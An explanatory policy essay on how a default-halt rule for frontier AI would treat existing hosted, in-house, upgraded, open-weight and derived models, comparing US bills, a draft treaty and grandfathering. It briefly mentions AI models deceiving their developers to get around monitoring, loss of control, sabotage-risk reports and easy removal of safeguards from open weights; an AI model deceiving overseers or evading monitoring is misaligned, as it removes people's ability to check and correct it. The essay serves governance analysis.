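# How a default halt on frontier AI would treat existing and open-weight models

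## The default-halt rule and the models that exist when it begins

A default-halt rule would forbid companies to continue work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, unless they first show that the work is safe enough. The developer would show this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which a regulator would have to accept. This procedure suits a model that nobody has built yet, because the company can wait for the regulator's decision before training or releasing it. It suits existing models less well. On the start date, the day the rule begins to apply, some models will already be in use by customers, others will be in use inside the companies that made them, and others will be stored as files on computers that no regulator has a list of.

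No country has enacted such a rule in full, though the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would enact part of one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed measures it saw as missing from the country's AI regulation, including safety evidence before release, controls on training and internal use, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A default-halt rule would need most of these.

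### Who has to prove what

Ordinarily, a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before taking it off the market, so the product stays on sale while its danger is unknown. A default-halt rule reverses this by stopping work on frontier AI for as long as nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, worked out what the reversal would mean for AI. They took the idea from industries where it is routine. The designer of a nuclear reactor, for example, must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. For AI, they proposed that regulators name categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and that developers prove they stay under it. Their ceilings, which they offer only as illustrations, are 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control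 over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The technical evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or how it was trained, and the developer would add evidence about its own security, safety culture and emergency planning.

A safety case is the document that presents such a proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

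Buhl and colleagues also sketch an example in which an imaginary developer undertakes to show that the yearly probability of its model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues, using tests for dangerous capabilities, that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The case allows for up to a year of improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for further training up to about 10% of the computation used in the first large training run. Past either limit, the developer must write a new case, so a model that passed would not have passed permanently. The argument from incapability also gets weaker as models become more capable, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for more dangerous systems.

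Under a default halt, a developer who can prove safety may go ahead, so the rule is not formally a ban. In practice it could be close to one, because everything stops if no developer can write a safety case that the regulator accepts. How strict the rule is depends on how good safety cases are and how demanding the regulator is.

### Safety cases in 2026

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, defence and the car industry adopted it later. AI developers are still experimenting with it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), a trial run, concluded that the company's Claude models then in service carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's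 *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much closer to the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Outside reviewers have had mixed views of these documents. The original review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. That finding does not show that the risk is high, so its effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. An unsupported claim of safety is not grounds for a halt where the regulator must prove danger, but under a default halt, a regulator who agreed with METR would have had to refuse permission.

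The August report fared better. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviewers had extensive non-public data, but their colleagues Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but it had the right to veto publication, and a regulator could hardly accept those terms.

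OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supports part of the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that AI developers tend to finish a system, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found no problem. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of choices they made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. A regulator could require this practice for future models, but it is too late to do so for a model that a company trained last year. The company has already made the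 design decisions and can document them only if it kept the records.

Customers are in an even weaker position. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. The firm could build its own safety argument on a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers do not currently give customers such a case.

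### Weights, servers and copies

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first large training run, called pre-training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch takes 10^26 FLOP to train, so the 10% allowance for further training is 10^25 FLOP.

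Post-training is all the training after that first run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods change the weights, so two versions of a product can share a name but have different weights. Developers can also make a model more capable without training it, by writing better prompts or giving it better tools.

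What a government can later do about a model depends on who holds its weights. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a partner company, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The operator can watch for misuse, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone, either by its own choice or on a regulator's order. After a shutdown, customers keep only the answers they have already received.

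The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model with no connection to the developer. Some of these models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin wants the United States to build more open-weight models, but grants that users can often remove the safeguards easily and that developers cannot recall a model once somebody has downloaded it. The developer can delete its own copy and ask download sites to delete theirs, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines and usually cannot find out where they are.

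The developer of a hosted model can base part of its safety case on monitoring and on control over who gets access, but it can promise neither once the weights are public.

Open-weight models are also not fully open source, in the sense of coming with everything needed to rebuild them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone other than the original developer who had to write a safety case for a downloaded model could test it as much as they liked, but would know little about how it was trained.

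### The models in existence in December 2026

The leading hosted models come from American companies, and their order changes every few months. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second, citing tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Newer releases have since overtaken both. Mozilla found that four closed models led the same firm's 1 September ranking, with four open models directly behind them.

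Companies also have models they haven't released. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model, "Model 2", more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company described Model 2 as "heavily used" by its staff, who used it to write software, generate training data for other models and automate engineering work. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and it is much harder to say how many such models exist across the industry.

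Most of the capable open-weight model families are Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July, and has since published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. The other main models are Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. There are fewer large, original American models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The best open models match the scores of the best closed ones about two to five months later.

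People have modified the models in these families to make a very large number of derived models. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, now holds more than 3 million models, and over 170,000 of them derive from Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on the company's autumn survey. The regulator's task is smaller than these totals suggest, because a frontier rule would not need to cover most of these models. In the summer survey, which 华尔街见闻 summarised, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and models with more than 100 billion weights made up only about 1% of all downloads among those of known size. The rule would be relevant to the large derived models, which are often adapted from another country's models. Most of the open models of over 100 billion weights that American organisations published between January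 and July were adaptations of Chinese ones.

### Five test cases

Five cases cover the main ways in which a model can already exist, or come out of one that does.

- **Model A** is a hosted model that its developer released before the start date, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Customers use it every day, and the developer can switch it off.
- **Model B** is an in-house model. Its developer finished it before the start date, has never released it, and uses it for its own work, as Anthropic's staff used Model 2.
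- **Model C** is Model A after a large post-training upgrade. The developer starts from the old weights and, after the start date, puts the model through a long run of reinforcement learning that makes it markedly more capable. The name and the servers may be the same as before.
- **Model D** is an open-weight model that its developer published before the start date. Kimi K3 is an example. Copies are in the hands of people in many countries, and the developer cannot call them back.
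- **Model E** is a derived model that someone makes from Model D after the start date. The maker may be a large company or one person with rented hardware, and need not have had any contact with the developer of D.

Model E covers a wide range, from compressed versions that run on smaller machines to versions trained to do things the original could not. Governments have already faced the problem of deciding which derived models a restriction covers. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, noted that it was unclear how the order would apply to fine-tuned versions, or to models that other companies had trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A model trained on those outputs may contain none of DeepSeek's weights.

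## What the rule regulates: training, possession, use or release

The wording of the DeepSeek order left its effect on derived models unclear, and the wording of a default halt would likewise decide what happens to the five test cases. Its drafters would mainly have to choose which act to forbid, such as training a model or offering it to customers, and how to determine which models the rule covers. A law against training models above a certain size would not affect Model A, which has already been trained. A law against possessing a model with certain dangerous abilities could force the developer to delete Model A, even though making it was legal.

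### Acts that end and acts that continue

A halt could forbid people to train a frontier model, possess one, fund one, use one inside a company, offer one to customers or publish its weights. A ban on training would come too late for Models A, B and D, which have already been trained, but it would still stop the upgrade that produces Model C and any further training that produces Model E. A ban on publishing weights cannot undo the release of Model D.

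Possessing a model, using it and offering it to others are continuing acts, so a ban on any of them applies to existing models from the start date. American law allows this. The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was lawful when the person did it, but in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925) the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally before the state banned its possession. The Court reasoned that the penalty was for continuing to possess the liquor after the ban. By the same reasoning, Congress could not punish a company for having trained Model A, but could punish it for still holding the weights after the start date. The company might argue that the government owed it compensation.

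A ban on offering frontier models to outsiders applies to Model A but not to Model B, while a ban on use, including by the developer's own staff, applies to both. A ban on possession applies to those two, to every downloaded copy of Model D, and to weights that nobody is running. A developer that had retired Model B but kept a backup would be breaking the law. So would a university group that had downloaded Model D to study its safety, unless the law made an exception for research. The only ways to comply would be to delete the weights or retrain the model until it no longer met the test.

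A ban on funding works more slowly. Model A's developer has to keep paying for servers and electricity, so the service might close if investors had to withdraw and customers' fees did not cover those costs. Model D can keep running without its developer's money, because the people who downloaded it pay for their own hardware.

California's frontier AI statute, which the legal site CounselStack reproduces, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. By that definition, Anthropic's staff did not deploy Model 2 when they used it to write software. But the statute's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. Either could happen with a model that has not been deployed. A legislature can therefore tie one duty to release and another to events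 inside the company.

AI companies' own promises to stop also cover different acts. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office collected three of them in a September 2026 press release. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". These phrases do not commit a company to withdraw a model that customers already use. Sanders's office said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its words, and it presented a bill that would hold them to their promises and go further.

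### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It is still the most useful text to examine because it combines a temporary pause with permanent prohibitions, and these affect existing models very differently.

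The best-known part of the Sanders bill is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of it. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes the bill's human-performance test as harder to meet, since a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks. The difference matters for existing models because a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, but would have a harder time showing that they beat people in most.

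The bill also prohibits systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" it. The six characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company.

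The pause covers advanced AI systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan. It would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. After that, developers and sellers of advanced AI could operate only under a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports.

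The pause appears not to affect systems that are already deployed. The sponsors' summary calls it a pause on "advanced AI development", and ABC News also describes a pause on development, with federal approval for deployment coming later. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. On this reading, customers could continue to use Model A during the pause, and the developer's staff could continue to use Model B. Further training of either would have to stop, so nobody could make Model C. When the pause ended, Model A's developer would need a charter to go on selling it.

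A pause on development could also prevent developers from fixing safety problems in existing models. Suppose the developer of Model A finds that the model gives useful help with making a poison. The usual remedy is to train the model further so that it refuses, which the pause might forbid. The developer could still put a filter in front of the model or close the service. Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would not yet be fully working during the pause. A default halt with the same structure would need an exception for training that only makes an existing model safer, and a way to check that the training did nothing else.

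The prohibition on precursor traits covers use and possession as well as development. If Model A shows a listed trait, its developer may not offer, use or keep it, even without developing it further. The same applies to the developer of Model B and to everyone who has a copy of Model D. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison for a person and, for a company, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

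### Whether the bill outlaws today's models

Del Schlangen argued in November 2026, in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill would make criminals of the companies behind AI that people already use. Much of the evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both are traits listed in the bill. If the sponsors are right, the bill forbids anyone from possessing those models.

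Schlangen also cites METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could debate whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the trait also covers a system that can "automate" research, and Schlangen points out that "greatly" does not qualify "automate".

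Two further complaints about the bill's breadth are that it bans systems for what they could do, whether or not they have caused harm, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that had read the METR estimate and the sponsors' press release could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, but a person who downloaded Model D to summarise documents would have a better defence.

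The objection to banning systems for harm they might cause is the weakest of these, because every default-halt rule does this, and nuclear licensing works the same way. Anyone who accepts a default halt on frontier AI has already accepted that a system can be illegal before it has hurt anybody.

The best reply to the main objection is that the bill makes little sense if it already bans every frontier model. If nobody could legally possess an advanced system, there would be no reason to pause development until the department had written its rules, or to issue charters to the companies that sell such systems. American courts try to read a statute so that each part has some effect, and a court could do that here by reading the traits narrowly. The capacity to automate "the process" of AI research might mean carrying out the whole process without people, not just helping researchers write code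 faster. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and they call for destruction only in the case of superintelligence. Under that plan, some systems with dangerous capabilities would have to stay in existence while somebody fixes them.

This reply is good, but it does not fix the wording. The narrow reading of "automate" contradicts the sponsors' description of current models and doesn't address the other traits. Almost any chatbot has the capacity to deceive humans, in the sense that it can write a convincing falsehood. Unless the prohibition has a minimum model size, or the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence substantially narrows it, that trait would bring in models small enough to run on a laptop. A company deciding whether to keep Model A in service would take a large risk if it relied on a court to read the wording generously, because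 the penalty for being wrong is prison.

The sponsors could answer that they mean to outlaw the strongest current models because they consider them dangerous. That position would be coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would also turn the bill into an immediate recall of Models A and B, a much larger step than the pause that most news coverage described. A drafter who wanted only the pause could limit the precursor prohibition to new systems or give existing ones a deadline for review.

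### Measuring computation or measuring ability

The bill uses a compute test for the pause and a capability test for the prohibitions. Both tests have faults, which matter more for some existing models than for others.

A compute test has the advantage that a developer can apply it before training begins. For the large models in question, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (number of training tokens),

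where a token is a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, shows how this works. According to its developer's technical report, it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and its first training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's line. This also means that the size of a published file says little by itself. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights do not tell a regulator how much computation went into training them.

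The same example shows that the test can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That puts GPT-4 above the line and DeepSeek-V3 below it, although DeepSeek-V3 does better on most standard benchmarks. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation, so a fixed line continues to cover old models that no longer matter while newer and stronger ones fall below it. A company that knows where the line is can also stop training just short of it, and can improve a model without adding much to the training total by training it on the outputs of a larger model or letting it spend longer on each answer.

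Legislators can change a compute threshold, but perhaps not quickly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the procedure for doing so in an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A large open-weight model could easily fall between the two bills' thresholds. If Model D took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the superintelligence bill would class it as advanced, but the Risk Evaluation Act would not cover it.

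A capability test measures the danger more directly, and it can cover small models as readily as large ones. Its main drawback is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a developer may find out only at the end of a training run that it has made something illegal. This is less of a problem for Models A, B and D, since evaluators can test them now. But results depend on how hard the evaluators try, and on the prompts and tools they use. A model whose weights have not changed might pass in December and fail in March because someone had found a better way to prompt it. Buhl and colleagues allowed for this in their sketch of a safety case by including a year's improvement in the surrounding software.

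The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the sponsors' summary extends the capability test to what a model could become. Only the developer can change the weights of Model A, and it can keep others from trying, whereas anyone can change the weights of Model D and, as Hedlin grants, users can often remove its safeguards with little effort. Two models with identical abilities on the day of the test could therefore get different results, which seems right because the published one carries more risk. The phrase also makes the publisher of Model D responsible for the most dangerous Model E that others could easily make from it. How far this responsibility extends depends on what counts as easy, and the summary gives no figure in money, time or computation. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning surely counts, but it is much less clear whether a month of reinforcement learning on a large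 cluster does.

A default halt could use both tests in sequence, with a low compute threshold to decide which developers must report and a capability test to decide which models need a safety case. The regulator would then not have to test millions of small models. It would still miss a small model with unusual abilities, unless it could also order a test of a model below the threshold.

### A duty to take part in testing

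In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It is much milder than the Sanders and Casar bill, but it covers some existing models that a pause on development would not affect. The bill creates a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer of an advanced system must take part and hand over code, training data, weights and training details when the Secretary asks. Nobody may deploy such a system without meeting these duties, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million per day.

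The Act's programme tests a system and gives the developer a formal report on its risks, but the developer may deploy the system whatever the report contains. The Act therefore places a condition on deployment but does not impose the burden of proof that defines a default halt. To make it a default halt, Congress would have to let the Secretary refuse permission when the evidence of safety was too weak.

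The Act defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes open-source release. A publisher of weights would therefore have to join the programme first. The wording leaves some doubt about Model A, because a hosted model never leaves its developer's custody. The more natural reading is that giving outsiders access counts as deployment. On that reading, the developer of Model A deploys it every day and must take part in the programme to continue. The Act contains no exemption for systems released before it became law.

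The Act also contains no transition period. The Secretary has 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, but the duty to take part has no later start date. Read literally, the Act would forbid developers to deploy a covered system until they had joined a programme that might not exist yet. A court would probably excuse them for that period. Any default halt would have this problem, usually on a larger scale, because the regulator needs time before it can approve systems.

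A developer that never releases Model B does not deploy it, so the Act's ban on deployment does not apply. But the duty to take part falls on anyone who designs, produces or owns an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and failing in that duty brings the same daily fine. The developer might reply that Model B is for its own staff and not for commerce. That argument would be weak if the model writes the company's commercial software, and perhaps stronger if staff use it only for experiments.

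The definition of a developer also includes a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, which would cover the makers of some versions of Model E. It includes owners as well, so a company that had downloaded a covered Model D for its business might legally be a developer. The company could hand over the weights but would have no training data or records to provide.

The daily fine suits hosted models better than published ones. The operator of Model A can stop the fine by switching the model off, but a developer that publishes weights without joining the programme commits the violation on publication and cannot reverse it. The Act does not specify whether that violation lasts one day or continues for as long as copies circulate.

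### Limits on training and on use in research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, proposes a draft treaty that mainly regulates training. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until the world had developed proper safeguards. Member countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, and would track AI chips to verify compliance. This limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3's training run.

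The treaty would treat new models far more strictly than either American bill would, and existing models more leniently than the precursor prohibition would. Its purpose is to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications they have, so Model A could remain in service despite having used much more than 10^24 operations. The separate limit on post-training makes this workable. Without it, a developer could keep improving a pre-treaty model indefinitely through runs that were each smaller than the original. The limit would stop a large upgrade such as Model C but permit most small fine-tuned versions of Model D, including some that remove safeguards, because such training takes very little computation. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, which might restrict what a developer's staff could do with Model B.

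Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for frontier companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A few members of Congress would go further on this point. Casar has called for a short bill against AI that improves itself, and Representative Ro Khanna planned a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

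Amodei's wait regulates one use of a model inside the company, so it is relevant to Model B, which a ban on release would miss. By itself, a fixed wait is weaker than a default halt because it ends on a set day whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. A company and its regulator would also have to agree on what makes a model "much stronger" than the one before, and a company that made many small upgrades might never trigger the wait. The wait would come too late for a model that was already helping to build its successor on the start date.

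### The five cases under each text

The table assumes that Models A to D exceed the compute thresholds in both American bills. "Unclear" means that the wording does not settle the question. The superintelligence bill has two columns because its pause and its prohibition on precursor traits lead to opposite results for most existing models.

| Model | Superintelligence bill: pause | Superintelligence bill: precursor traits | Risk Evaluation Act | Draft treaty | Amodei's plan |
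|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: hosted, already released | Stays in service; its developer needs a charter later | Illegal to offer or keep if it shows one trait | Developer must join the testing programme; no exemption for earlier releases | Stays in service | Stays in service unless another rule intervenes |
| **B**: in-house, never released | Use continues; further training stops | Illegal to use or keep if it shows one trait | Developer must join if the model is for use in commerce | Stays in use, within limits on dangerous research | Must wait before helping to build the next model, if much stronger; unclear if it already does so |
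| **C**: Model A after a large upgrade | Upgrade stops | Illegal to make or keep if it shows one trait | Allowed if the developer takes part in testing | Illegal if the upgrade takes more than 10^23 operations | Same wait as for B, if much stronger |
| **D**: open-weight, already published | No effect on existing copies | Illegal to possess if it shows one trait | No exemption; unclear whether people who hold copies count as developers | No limit based on past training; tracking of chips may affect large users | Aimed at frontier companies, so no direct effect on other holders |
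| **E**: made from Model D after the start date | Unclear whether the computation used for D counts | Illegal to make or keep if it shows one trait | Covers a maker who substantially modifies an advanced system | Illegal if post-training takes more than 10^23 operations | Relevant only if a frontier company makes it |

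## Exempting existing models

The texts in the table that allow Model A to stay in service do so mainly because they restrict some other act, such as training. A legislature could also forbid companies to offer frontier models but exempt those already doing so, which lawyers call grandfathering. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) defines it as allowing noncompliance by parties who already took part in an activity and followed the rules of the time. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to segregation-era voting laws in the United States. States set high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been eligible to vote, which in practice meant white citizens.

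Grandfathering existing models under a default halt would let a developer keep offering its model without an accepted safety case, while a competitor that finished an identical model a week later could not offer it until its safety case was accepted.

### Forms of exemption

An exemption can be permanent, like the one in US law that since 1986 has let civilians keep machine guns they lawfully held before a cutoff date. Under a similar exemption, Model A's developer would never have to write a safety case for the model.

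An exemption can also expire. An American city that bans a type of business from a district may let an existing one stay long enough for the owner to recover a fair part of the investment, and then close it without compensation. *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) gives the example of an adult bookshop. Lawyers call this amortization, and state courts disagree about it. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in 1991, and Mississippi's upheld it for billboards in 2001. A fair period for Model A would probably be short, since developers of frontier models expect to replace them within a year or two.

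Another kind of exemption lasts only while the product stays the same. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts many older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until someone significantly changes their design. Applying such an exemption to AI models would require deciding which upgrades end it.

A legislature can also limit the exemption to existing uses. A hospital that already summarises patient notes with Model A could continue, but the developer could not connect the model to a power grid. This form of exemption most closely matches how people already rely on a model, but it is hard to enforce for a general-purpose model because a customer can start a new use by typing a different question.

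Drafters can combine these forms, and they also have to decide what to exempt. American law exempts each registered machine gun individually, whereas the EU exempts whole product types. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets a manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

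### Reasons for an exemption

Shavell gives the best economic argument. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law then required, and a better and cheaper scrubber has since come on the market. A new factory should obviously install the better one. The old factory would pay its full price but gain only the difference between the two machines, so the law should require the change only if

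cost of new scrubber < expected harm with old scrubber − expected harm with new scrubber.

For example, the smoke might do $5 million of harm with no scrubber, $1.5 million with the old one and $1 million with the new one, which costs $800,000. A new factory would spend $800,000 to prevent $4 million of harm. The old factory, which already has the old scrubber, would spend $800,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm, so the new scrubber would cost more than the harm it prevents.

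The argument works because the old scrubber already prevents most of the harm. A developer that took few precautions with Model A has no equivalent safeguard. Shavell thinks an exemption can also make sense for someone who started before there was any rule, but then the justification has to come mainly from the cost of changing over. For a trained model, that cost could be very high if the only remedy were retraining it from scratch.

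Shavell also limits the argument to durable precautions, which keep working once paid for. It doesn't apply to continuing effort, such as how often a company inspects a tank for leaks, because more frequent inspection costs an old company no more than a new one. A frontier developer's monitoring, account checks and much of its security are continuing efforts. Even a generous exemption should therefore cover only how Model A was trained, and its developer should have to guard and monitor it as strictly as any new model.

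Besides this economic argument, supporters of an exemption can point to people's reliance on existing models, the lack of notice, the models' track record and the limited capacity of a new regulator.

People and firms have built Model A into their work, and a sudden withdrawal would hurt many who did nothing wrong. When developers retire old models, customers usually cope by moving to newer ones. A default halt would make this much harder, because every frontier model without an accepted safety case would disappear on the same day and no successor would be on its way. Customers would have to fall back on models too weak for the rule to cover. Their reliance is a strong reason to give them time, but it does not justify a permanent exemption or new uses. Shavell accepts that reliance is a reason for stable law, but rejects the claim that justified legal changes would discourage worthwhile activities.

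The complaint about notice is weaker, at least when it comes from large developers. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Serkin and Vandenbergh explain that where a regulation only reduces an investment's value, the Constitution protects only reasonable expectations. They advise governments to put warnings on record early so that investors cannot later claim surprise. AI developers have had such warnings. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause in some circumstances, and Senator Hawley's bill of September 2025 put conditions on deployment without exempting older models. Most bills never become law, so a company need not plan for each one to pass. Still, anybody who invested in a frontier model in 2026 could hardly call strict regulation unforeseeable, though a university group that downloaded Model D has a better complaint.

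Serkin and Vandenbergh propose announcing a rule long before it takes effect, so that owners can recover their investment in the meantime. They designed this for gas-fired power plants, which they want companies to build now in place of coal. They expect these plants to be useful for roughly thirty years before climate policy has to close them. A long notice period would suit a default halt poorly, because companies could use it to build the frontier models that the halt is meant to prevent.

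Supporters of an exemption can also argue that Model A has served millions of people without a disaster. How much this proves depends on how rare the feared event is. If disasters happen at random at a steady rate, and none has happened in *T* years, then statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that

yearly rate < about 3 ÷ *T*.

One year without a disaster rules out a rate above three disasters a year, which nobody had predicted. The hypothetical developer in Buhl and colleagues' safety case had to show that the yearly probability of disaster was below 1 in 10 million. Showing this from the service record alone would take about 30 million years without a disaster.

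The record is much better evidence about common failures. A billion conversations without a certain error suggest that it happens fewer than about three times per billion, provided somebody would have noticed it and future conversations resemble past ones. The second condition often fails because customers connect an old model to new tools and people who want to misuse it learn how. Model D has hardly any record, because nobody can see what most of its users do. A regulator could reasonably use service records to decide which models to examine first, but a year without reported incidents does not amount to a safety case.

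The regulator's limited capacity is the most convincing of the four arguments for an exemption. The EU found that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for its high-risk rules, so the July regulation postponed the main requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A new AI regulator would have the same trouble, although it would have far fewer models to examine if the rule covered only the frontier. A shortage of staff justifies temporary permission for models awaiting review, but not an exemption from review.

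### Reasons against

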